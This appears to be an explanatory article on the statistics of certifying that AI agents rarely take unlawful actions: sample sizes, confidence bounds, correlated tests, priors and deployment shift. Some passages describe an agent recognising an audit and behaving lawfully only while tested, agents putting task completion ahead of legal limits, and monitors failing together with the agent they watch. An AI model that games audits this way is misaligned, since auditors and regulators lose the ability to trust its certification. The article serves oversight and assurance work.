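# Statistical assurance from finite audits of rare unlawful actions by AI agents

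## What an audit of unlawful AI agent actions is meant to show

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions such as browsing websites, running code, sending messages and spending money. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use a definition by Helen Toner and colleagues, under which agents "pursue more complex goals in more complex environments" than earlier systems and do their own planning.

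An AI agent that can use a computer can break the law in ways that people do with one, such as fraud, extortion and copyright infringement. In an audit for unlawful actions, auditors run an agent through a limited number of test cases, check what it did in each, and infer how often it would break the law in cases that nobody tested. The inference has to be statistical because agents built on language models can behave differently when they repeat the same assignment, and no set of tests contains every assignment users will give them.

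### Law-following AI

Much of the legal interest in such audits comes from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that developers should design agents to refuse unlawful acts even when their principal (the person or organisation they work for) orders or rewards those acts. A law-following agent stays loyal to its principal within the law, and it also avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful orders. The paper proposes that the law impose duties on agents directly, without making them legal persons, and argues that the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

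They contrast this design with what they call an AI henchman, a loyal agent that takes the law into account only because breaking it can have bad consequences. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because a speeding stop could expose the drugs. A henchman would likewise avoid many violations, especially ones that are easy to detect and trace to its principal. Detection is likely during an audit, so a henchman that recognised the test could obey the law and pass. Current models may be able to recognise such tests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow law, lists recognising safety tests among the behaviours that researchers have already documented.

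Courts can punish violations after they happen, and O'Keefe and colleagues want such liability to play a part, but they expect it to fail in some settings. Illegal behaviour by a deployed agent may be hard to detect, and its causal role in a harm may be hard to prove. Some companies will lack the money to pay damages, and government bodies and officials often have immunity from suit. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose a licence for high-stakes uses, under which nobody may deploy an agent until it has achieved "some minimal score" in an evaluation of how well it follows the law.

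Several of the article's other ideas depend on the same evaluation. Congress could make official actions void if they came from an agent not shown to be law-following. Government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that lack a digital identity showing that they met a minimum benchmark score. Chips could refuse to run uncertified agents. Even the lightest version, requiring developers to disclose how reliably their agents follow particular laws, depends on someone having measured that reliability. The article leaves the measurement and the passing score to later research.

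### The terms of an audit

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its purchasing. The agent will compare offers, negotiate prices, fill in customs forms and pay invoices. Before deployment, an auditor gives the agent 3,000 purchasing tasks in a realistic test environment and reviews the record of each.

The auditor is looking for *unlawful actions*, which are things an agent does that would break a law if a person in its place did them knowingly. Examples include entering a false value on a customs form and agreeing with a rival bidder on what each will charge. The comparison with a person is necessary because the law does not currently place duties on AI systems themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 makes the same comparison. It covers, among other things, conduct by an AI model that would constitute murder, assault, extortion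 or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Kolt and colleagues point to similar wording in California and New York.

Many offences require a mental state such as intent, and there is no agreed way to establish one in a machine. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that most participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, the view that an agent has whatever mental state best explains and predicts its behaviour. Many others remained sceptical of giving AI systems mental states at all. The word "knowingly" means that the auditor assumes the agent's knowledge, and so can count violations without resolving this dispute. But the count then includes some innocent mistakes. If the purchasing agent misreads a supplier's invoice and declares the wrong value, the audit records a violation where a court might acquit a person.

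The auditor must also decide whose law applies. An agent may work for a buyer in one country, run on servers in another and pay a supplier in a third. Kolt and colleagues treat the jurisdiction, the areas of law and the method of interpretation as choices that someone must make explicitly. Two auditors who chose differently could review the same 3,000 records and report different numbers of violations without either making an error.

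The *violation rate* is the share of units, here tasks, in which an unlawful action occurs. An agent that breaks the law in two of every 1,000 tasks has a violation rate of 0.2%. The *threshold* is the rate that the agent must be shown to stay below. For the purchasing agent, it will be one task in 1,000, or 0.1%. A *clean audit* is one in which no violation was observed.

Suppose the audit finds no violations in the purchasing agent's 3,000 tasks. An agent with a true violation rate of exactly one in 1,000 would complete any one task lawfully with probability 0.999. If the tasks are independent, it would complete all 3,000 lawfully with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agent with a higher rate would be less likely to do so. The audit therefore rules out rates of one in 1,000 or more at a *confidence level* of 95%. The *upper confidence bound*, the highest violation rate still compatible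 with the result at that confidence level, is just under 0.1%.

The 95% figure describes the auditing procedure, which will pass at most 5% of agents whose true rate is at or above the threshold. Passing such an agent is a *false certification*. A certified agent does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the threshold, because that chance also depends on which agents are submitted for testing. If every agent submitted had a true rate of exactly one in 1,000, the auditor would certify only about five in every hundred, and all of those certificates would be false.

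Finally, the auditor drew the 3,000 tasks from a particular mix of situations, called the *audited distribution*. The *deployment distribution* is the mix that the agent meets in use. The two can differ if, for example, the auditor drew the tasks from last year's orders for office supplies and the company then uses the agent for construction contracts abroad. The first item in the workshop proceedings' checklist for judging an AI benchmark is whether its inputs represent real-world distributions. Other items are how subjective the correct answers are, whether the benchmark will stay valid over time, whether its questions might leak into training data, and whether developers can game it.

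### No violation seen, a low rate, and safety

People who hear that an agent "passed" may take any of three different claims from it. They need different evidence.

"No violation was seen" means that whoever reviewed the records of the agent's past actions found nothing unlawful in them. This can be true even if the audit was very weak. An agent that breaks the law once in every 1,000 tasks has a 97% chance of a clean result on 30 tasks. The statement can also be true because the reviewer missed a violation, for example by never opening a message in which the purchasing agent agreed prices with a rival.

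"The violation rate is below one in 1,000" is a claim about tasks that the agent has not yet done. To support it, the auditor needs enough cases drawn independently and at random from a described source, a reviewer who catches violations, and a stated confidence level. Even then, the claim covers only the audited distribution and the version of the agent that the auditor tested. An agent with a new model, a new tool or rewritten instructions is a different agent for statistical purposes.

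An agent's violation rate can change greatly with the mix of tasks, even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent accepts half of all kickbacks that suppliers offer it and otherwise obeys the law. If one audited task in 3,000 involves such an offer, its violation rate in the audit is one in 6,000, well below the threshold, and it has about a 61% chance of a clean result. If one task in 100 involves such an offer after deployment, the rate there is one in 200, which is five times the threshold.

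"The agent is safe to deploy" is a stronger claim still. It requires the low rate to hold in deployment and a judgement about consequences. At half the threshold, an agent that handles a million purchases a year would still break the law in about 500 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those violations are, which the rate does not measure because a late tax filing and a bribe count equally.

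Safety also involves harms that an audit of lawfulness does not cover, so even a violation rate of zero would not show that an agent is safe. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, necessary but not sufficient. The law does not address many questions that matter to people, so an agent could treat suppliers badly or waste the company's money without breaking the law. Kolt and colleagues also note that strict compliance can sometimes be unjust or harmful, and that legal systems excuse some violations, such as those covered by the defence of necessity.

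### How much failure the proposal allows

O'Keefe and colleagues, who advocate law-following AI, say that their agents should be able to run some legal risk, and a footnote says that they expect these agents to break the law occasionally. They give two main reasons. It is often hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, so an agent that never risked a violation would have to refuse a good deal of lawful work. Legal systems also need some disobedience to develop. They also rank laws by importance, and obeying the constitution and the core of the criminal law matters much more to them than avoiding jaywalking.

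The workshop participants reached a similar view from research on perfect enforcement. People often resent complete enforcement even of laws they support, and traffic laws are the usual example. Automatic compliance could also lead to rules being applied more strictly than legislators ever expected. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues conclude that an agent probably should not be perfectly rigorous in obeying the law, at least for many laws.

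This makes an audit by sampling a reasonable tool for the proposal. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance as one of several design choices and name two options for it, a probabilistic specification and a formal guarantee. A formal guarantee would be a proof that the agent cannot break a given rule. A finite number of test cases cannot provide such a proof, but it can support a statement that violations are rarer than some rate.

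The literature does not give a figure for the tolerable rate of unlawful actions. The closest proposal in the proceedings concerns negligence, and treats an AI system as behaving unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, "engaged in the same type of conduct." An auditor could apply this rule, given data on the other actors. But it counts only injuries, and many unlawful acts injure no identifiable person. It also leaves open whether other actors' record is the right standard for a tolerable rate.

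The question already applies to agents now in use. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whether agents respect US copyright law, and its findings suggest that they tend to put completing the task ahead of legal constraints. A company that sets a threshold for such agents cannot assume that they will meet it by default.

### What the law requires

No AI law in force appears to set a maximum violation rate for agents. Kolt and colleagues observe that prominent US and EU regulations do not even require anyone to test whether AI systems' actions comply with the law, either before or after deployment.

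The annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 do not fill this gap, because they concern large frontier developers, which are companies with revenue above $500 million that train the models requiring the most computation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have otherwise similar laws but no such audit requirement. Under the Illinois act, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to manage and disclose catastrophic risk, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The act leaves developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and prescribes no number of test cases. The auditor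 must describe the method used, but could sign the report without giving an agent any tasks. The act would not cover the company with the purchasing agent if that company had only bought access to someone else's model.

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses more statistical language. Its section titled *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but it gives no values for the thresholds and does not single out unlawful actions as the thing to measure.

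China does set numerical thresholds in a standard for chatbots and other generative services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It is a recommended standard rather than a law, although regulators refer to such standards when they enforce AI rules. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a service must correctly refuse at least 95% of 300 test questions that it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 legitimate questions. These thresholds apply to answers, so meeting them is little evidence of what an agent will do with a company's money.

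A 5% pass mark does not by itself give statistical assurance that a service's true failure rate is 5% or lower. A service can fail on 15 of the 300 questions and still pass. If its true failure rate were 6%, it would fail on 18 questions on average, but it would fail on 15 or fewer in more than a quarter of such tests. To keep false certifications down to 5%, an auditor would have to allow a lower failure rate in the test than the rate being certified. Asking more questions would not remove that need, because a service whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would still pass about half the time.

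## How many test cases a threshold requires

An auditor who wants to certify that an agent's violation rate is below a threshold must work out how many test cases that requires. The simplest rule is to pass the agent only if the audit finds no violations.

### The zero-violation formula

The calculation for the purchasing agent's 3,000 tasks works for any threshold p. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly p has a clean audit of n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants that chance to be no higher than some small number α (alpha), which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α for n gives

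n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounded up to whole cases, the formula gives these numbers:

| Threshold | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold requires ten times as many test cases. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

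When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, n clean cases give an upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it well known. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality because nobody had died in a series of operations.

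*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the clean record does not show that the new dye is as safe.

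The formula assumes that the grader (the person or model that decides whether an action broke the law) catches every violation. If the grader catches only 80% of them, an agent that breaks the law in 0.1% of cases will appear to do so in 0.08%, and the auditor needs 3,744 clean cases instead of 2,995.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several bounds of this kind compounds their pessimism. Suppose an auditor sees no violations in 3,000 tasks and calculates a separate bound of 0.1% for each of ten offences. These bounds add up to 1%, but because the audit found no violations of any kind, the bound on the total rate is also 0.1%. The auditor should calculate the bound directly for the quantity that matters.

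*Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios* (Zhang and Kang, 2026) applies more general bounds to coding and web-browsing agents. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which also works when each case gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, but is much looser for rare events. With 3,000 clean cases, the paper's version gives an upper bound of about 2.5%, or 25 times the exact one, and it would take about 1.8 million clean cases to reach 0.1%. The paper also uses conformal prediction, which bounds the score of the next case rather than the average rate. If fewer than 5% of cases are violations, its 95% guarantee is only that the next case has at least a 95% chance of being lawful, which can't show whether the violation rate is below 0.1%.

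### Allowing some violations

An auditor can also pass agents that commit a few violations if the test uses more cases. The standard tool is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. If the auditor sees k violations in n cases, the upper bound is the violation rate at which an agent would have a 5% chance of committing k or fewer. With k = 0, this is the formula above. For small thresholds, the test needs about 3.00/p cases if the auditor allows no violations, 4.74/p if the auditor allows one, and 6.30/p if the auditor allows two.

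China's standard for generative services allows a service to fail on 15 of 300 questions, or 5%. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, an auditor could allow at most eight failures in 300 questions.

The auditor has to choose the number of violations allowed before testing begins. Suppose the auditor plans 2,995 cases, finds one violation, and then extends the test to 4,742 cases because a test of that length allows one. An agent with a violation rate exactly at the 0.1% threshold now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

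Allowing violations is worth the extra cases because requiring a clean audit fails many good agents. With 2,995 cases and a threshold of 0.1%, an agent whose true rate is half the threshold gets a clean audit only about 22% of the time. Even an agent at a tenth of the threshold fails about a quarter of the time. A test's *power* is its chance of passing an agent whose true rate is below the threshold. The table shows how power rises with the number of violations allowed, with the false certification rate held at 5%.

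| Violations allowed | Cases needed for a 0.1% threshold | Chance of passing at half the threshold | Chance of passing at a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A developer who expects to face a clean-audit rule needs an agent whose true violation rate is far below the threshold. To have a 95% chance of passing the 2,995-case audit, the agent would need a true rate of about one violation in 58,000 cases.

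### Testing again after a failure

Developers will usually try to fix an agent that fails and submit it again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem in real software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company offered to show the regulator that the software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 shutdown demands. The two sides agreed on 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence.

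If the software failed once, 6,636 demands in total would still give the same statistical result. But no regulator would license a reactor with a known software fault, so the company would have to fix the fault first. Littlewood and Wright object to then repeating the original test from the start, because this ignores the failure in the first test, and because even unimproved software will eventually pass if its makers can keep trying. Likewise, an AI agent exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each audit, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14.

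Littlewood and Wright's alternative is to keep counting all the demands and failures so far, as if the fix had changed nothing. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then handle 5,635 more without failing, which is a longer test than the original. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more. They acknowledge that this rule ignores the possibility that the fix introduces a new fault. The omission is serious for AI agents, because retraining an agent to stop one violation may change its behaviour in unrelated tasks. The cases it passed before retraining may therefore no longer be good evidence of how it behaves, though its earlier failures still count as a warning.

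### Correlated cases

All these numbers apply only if the cases are independent, which is rarely true of tests for AI agents. Auditors often write many scenarios from the same template and run each one several times because agents' behavior varies from run to run. Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so the tenth run adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for similarity among related runs with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of related cases. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 if runs in the same group are no more alike than runs in different groups, and 1 if runs in the same group always have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would provide about as much information.

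Suppose the auditor of the purchasing agent had written 300 scenarios and run each ten times, with ρ equal to 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 811 independent cases. A clean result then gives an upper bound of about 0.37%, nearly four times the threshold. The effective sample size cannot exceed 300/0.3, or 1,000, however many times the auditor repeats the 300 scenarios, so meeting the threshold requires more scenarios.

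An agent might break the law in 30% of its runs on one scenario in every 300, and never on the others. Its overall violation rate would be 0.1%, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario would be about 0.3. An audit of 300 randomly chosen scenarios has about a 37% chance of including none of the scenarios that trigger violations, in which case no number of repetitions will reveal one. With ten runs per scenario, the audit has about a 38% chance of finding no violations, but an auditor who treated the runs as independent would calculate that chance as 5%.

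The design effect would predict 44% here, so it is only a rough guide. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of cases alongside one from a model that represents the correlation directly. Kaur also finds that developers almost never publish the information readers would need to make the correction. An early example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave four bad results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

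### What existing test suites are large enough to show

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used suites of safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Most of them test whether a chatbot gives harmful answers rather than whether an agent acts unlawfully, but the calculation is the same. The table gives Kaur's figures for false certification, the chance that a system with a given true rate of harmful outputs produces none in n independent trials.

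| True rate | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 items needed to certify a rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to certify a rate below 0.1%. AdvBench, one of the best-known suites, has 520 prompts. A system that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would, more often than not, give no harmful answers on it.

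Kaur's calculation uses only the suites' size and treats their items as independent, so it does not show that seven of them can certify anything in practice. One of the eight suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also found that the prompts in two of the main suites differ measurably from ordinary users' requests.

Comparing two systems takes more data than certifying one. If the old model's harm rate is 1% and the new model's is 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. On the eight suites, the chance of detecting such an improvement ranges from 15% to 59%.

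#### The boundary

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an agent's violation rate is either p or half of p, and an auditor wants to know which. A clean audit of n cases multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 cases and p = 0.1%, this factor is 0.77. An auditor who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. It takes 1,386 clean cases to halve the odds and 9,204 to divide them by 100.

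How far the odds that an agent is bad should fall before deployment depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If deploying a bad agent does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one, and the auditor starts from even odds, a clean result must divide the odds by 100 to justify deployment. At p = 0.01%, that takes 92,097 cases.

Any limit on the number of test cases sets a violation rate below which an audit cannot change the odds by the required amount. Kaur takes 100,000 cases as the limit. An auditor who only wants to halve the odds can then do so for rates down to about 1.4 in 100,000, while one who wants to divide them by 100 can do so only for rates above about one in 11,000. With a limit of a million cases, both rates would be ten times lower. These limits apply to passive testing with independent cases. An attack campaign that nearly always succeeds against bad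 agents and seldom against good ones could provide more evidence per trial.

#### Clean results and single failures

Kaur finds that the rate determines whether one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, although many critics of safety testing hold that one failure outweighs any number of passes. Kaur compares a violation rate of p with a rate of half p, using 520 cases. When p = 0.01%, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by only 1.03, while one violation multiplies them by 1.95, so the violation is much stronger evidence. When p = 1%, a clean result divides the odds by about 14, and exactly one violation divides them by about 7. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.13%.

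The result for 1% is easy to misread because the single violation also favours the *safer* hypothesis. An agent with a 1% rate would commit about five violations in 520 cases, so seeing only one suggests that its rate is lower. In a test of this size, a single violation counts against the agent but carries less weight than a clean result only for rates from about 0.13% to 0.27%.

The comparison also understates how much evidence a failure can provide about rare violations. Kaur compares each violation rate with a rate half as large, so one violation never multiplies the odds by more than two. If the alternative were a rate 100 times lower, one violation could multiply the odds by nearly 100. A reproduced failure also proves that the agent can commit the violation, which is sometimes what the auditor most wants to know.

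### Prior beliefs

Many readers want to know the probability that this particular agent's violation rate is below the threshold, which a confidence level does not give. Bayesian statistics can provide it, but the auditor must first state a *prior*, a description of how likely each violation rate was before the audit. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas of this kind for software, combining test results with prior assumptions and information about the inputs.

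The usual prior is a *beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which roughly represents what one would know after seeing *a* violations in *a* + *b* cases. After *n* clean cases it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), and the expected violation rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

An auditor who claims to know nothing in advance might use the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The auditor then needs 2,994 clean cases for a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. Littlewood and Wright prove that the uniform prior always requires one case fewer than the Clopper–Pearson method.

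The uniform prior is an odd description of ignorance, even though this close agreement can make it look neutral, because it assumes a 50% chance that the agent breaks the law in most of its tasks. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard "uninformative" prior, only about 1,920 clean cases are needed for the same conclusion. Winkler and colleagues show that the results from such priors differ most when no events have been observed. For the new contrast dye, different symmetric priors give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the old dye's known risk gives 0.11%.

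They argue that analysts should state what they believe rather than pick a pessimistic number to be safe, because pessimism can backfire. Their example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using a prior based on medical advice, so the "conservative" figure understated the danger. An auditor could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a grader that has never raised a false alarm, which would make the grader's first report of a violation look less credible than it is.

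#### Worst-case priors

Few auditors could defend a complete prior for an AI agent. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not require one. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the prior that is least favourable to the system among those consistent with these beliefs (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

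Suppose an assessor is 75% confident before the audit that the purchasing agent's violation rate is at most 0.01%, but specifies nothing else about the rate. The least favourable prior then assigns 75% probability to a rate of exactly 0.01% and 25% to a rate just above the 0.1% threshold. About 2,050 clean cases raise the probability that the agent's rate is below the threshold to at least 95%. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3,270 clean cases, and one who starts with 10% needs about 5,710.

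A clean audit gives no additional assurance to an assessor who believes only that the agent's rate of unlawful actions is probably below 0.1%, but has no belief about how far below. This is because, in the worst case, the rate is either just below the threshold or just above it, and no feasible test can distinguish the two.

Worst-case priors can require many more test cases than a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst prior consistent with them, the requirement rises to between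 about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. This is partly because the uniform prior gives reliable systems very little probability. It puts the chance that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 at only one in 10,000. An assessor with evidence for a more favourable prior would need fewer demands.

Salako and Zhao also drop the assumption that test results are independent. They find that if the assessor gives even a small probability to strong correlation between the results, a long enough run of clean results can lower confidence in the system. A good but imperfect system should eventually fail, so perfect results over a very long test begin to suggest a problem with the test, such as cases that are too easy or failures that go undetected. An AI agent might also produce perfect results by recognising the test and behaving well throughout it.

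Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system would also never fail. But if the assessor starts with a 70% belief that the system has no faults and a 10% belief that results are positively correlated, worst-case confidence still cannot rise above about 87.5%. Salako and Zhao consider possible perfection a reasonable assumption for simple reactor protection software, but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. Agents built on language models are more like self-driving cars than reactor protection software.

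### The older arguments from software reliability

Engineers had a version of this debate in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft and power plants. The best-known pessimistic argument comes from the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

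They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the rate at which the software improves. In data from six programs, even if the trend had continued perfectly, finding just the last bug before the software reached the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Developers can also write several versions of a program and have them vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and do so independently, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as Butler and Finelli were trying to avoid.

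*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If software has run for some time without failing, and the assessor has no other information, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, with a uniform prior, the purchasing agent has about an even chance of completing its next 3,000 tasks lawfully after 3,000 clean ones. Its chance of making the next million purchases without a violation is about 0.3%.

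They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A developer's good record helps only a little. If ten earlier products all met the requirement, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will too is 11 in 12. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining the evidence does not improve confidence dramatically. They think someone who wants to claim a very low failure rate after a short test must have been nearly convinced of it beforehand.

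#### Replies

One reply is that the argument does not apply to modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. A threshold of one in 1,000, which the reactor software had to meet, is modest by that standard.

The reactor's target could be so modest because the reactor also had a simple backup system that did not use software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the software's surroundings this way, so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. British guidelines at the time did not let nuclear operators assume that software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A company could likewise limit its agent's payments or have someone approve the agent's customs forms.

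The results on voting software are a reason for caution about how much credit to give such safeguards. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in one task in 1,000 and a monitor misses one violation in 100. Multiplying these rates to get one in 100,000 assumes that the two fail independently. But the cases that mislead the agent may also mislead the monitor, especially if both use similar language models. In the worst case, the monitor misses every violation the agent attempts, and the combined rate is still one in 1,000.

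Another reply is that some systems can be tested much faster than they operate. Butler and Finelli's figures are so large partly because flight software must handle ten or more inputs a second for hours, and because testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of the expensive systems the two had in mind. They accepted that statistical testing could work for a system that can be tested quickly in this way and receives few inputs. By their calculations, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing.

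AI agents are closer to this exception, because developers can run thousands of copies at once. If each test case takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies could complete the 29,956 cases for a threshold of 0.01% in about five hours. The cases for a threshold of one in a billion would still take about 57 years. Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If a lawyer spent five minutes on each of the 29,956 records, the review would take about 2,500 hours.

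## When deployment differs from the audited situations

The bounds in the previous section apply only to the audited distribution. They do not limit how often the agent will break the law in deployment without an assumption about how the deployment distribution relates to the audited one.

Suppose the purchasing agent breaks the law in every public tender it handles and in no other task. If only one audited task in 100,000 is a public tender, the agent's violation rate in the audited distribution is 0.001%, one hundredth of the threshold, and it has a 97% chance of a clean result on 3,000 tasks. If a city government then deploys it in an office where 90% of tasks are public tenders, its violation rate there is 90%. The auditor's bound of 0.1% was correct for the audited mix of tasks, but it does not apply to the office's mix.

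Kaur uses the same construction to prove that, in general, a clean test result alone is compatible with almost any failure rate in deployment. The situations in which a system fails can be arbitrarily rare in the test and arbitrarily common in deployment.

About 300,000 test cases would probably reveal this agent's violations, but no number would if the audited distribution contained no public tenders. An agent that always obeys the law and one that breaks it only in situations the audit never samples produce identical audit results, so no statistical procedure can distinguish them. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a paper on systems that may decline some of their cases, proves a result of this kind. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how much of deployment the test could never have sampled, not on the sample size.

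### Assumptions that restore a bound

An auditor might assume that 99% of deployment tasks follow the audited mix, and assume nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case the agent breaks the law in all of that 1%, so a bound of 0.1% in the audit becomes 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, in deployment.

Alternatively, the auditor might assume that no situation is more than B times as common in deployment as in the audit. The deployment rate is then at most B times the audited rate, because each situation that leads to a violation contributes at most B times as much. With B = 10, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1%.

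| Assumption about deployment | Bound on the deployment rate after a 0.1% audit bound |
|---|---|
| Same mix as the audit | 0.1% |
| No situation more than 10 times as common | 1% |
| 1% of tasks unsampled, the rest in the audited mix | 1.1% |
| 1% of tasks unsampled, no other situation more than 10 times as common | 2% |
| None | 100% |

More testing helps with only some of these. If B is 10, the auditor can restore the 0.1% bound by running 29,956 clean cases instead of 2,995. But if the audit never samples situations that make up 1% of deployment, the bound stays above 1% however many cases the auditor runs.

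Either assumption can give the tighter bound. The purchasing agent that accepts half of all kickbacks was offered a kickback in one of every 3,000 audited tasks and one of every 100 deployment tasks. Offers are therefore 30 times as common in deployment, and multiplying the audited bound of 0.1% by 30 gives a bound of 3%. The deployment mix can also be described as the audited mix with about 0.97% of extra kickback offers, and adding that share to the audited bound gives a bound of about 1.07%. Both bounds are above the true rate of 0.5%.

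The two bounds can differ greatly. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed share of deployment concentrates on an ever smaller set of situations. If 1% of the agent's deployment tasks used an invoice form that appeared in one audited task in a million, B would be about 10,000 and the bound based on it would be useless. The other bound would still be about 1.1%.

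### Importance weighting

If the auditor knows how the two mixes differ, *importance weighting* can correct for the difference. Each test case gets a weight, its share of deployment divided by its share of the audit. The estimated deployment rate is then

(1/n) × the sum of the weights of the cases with violations

where n is the number of cases. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) credits the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

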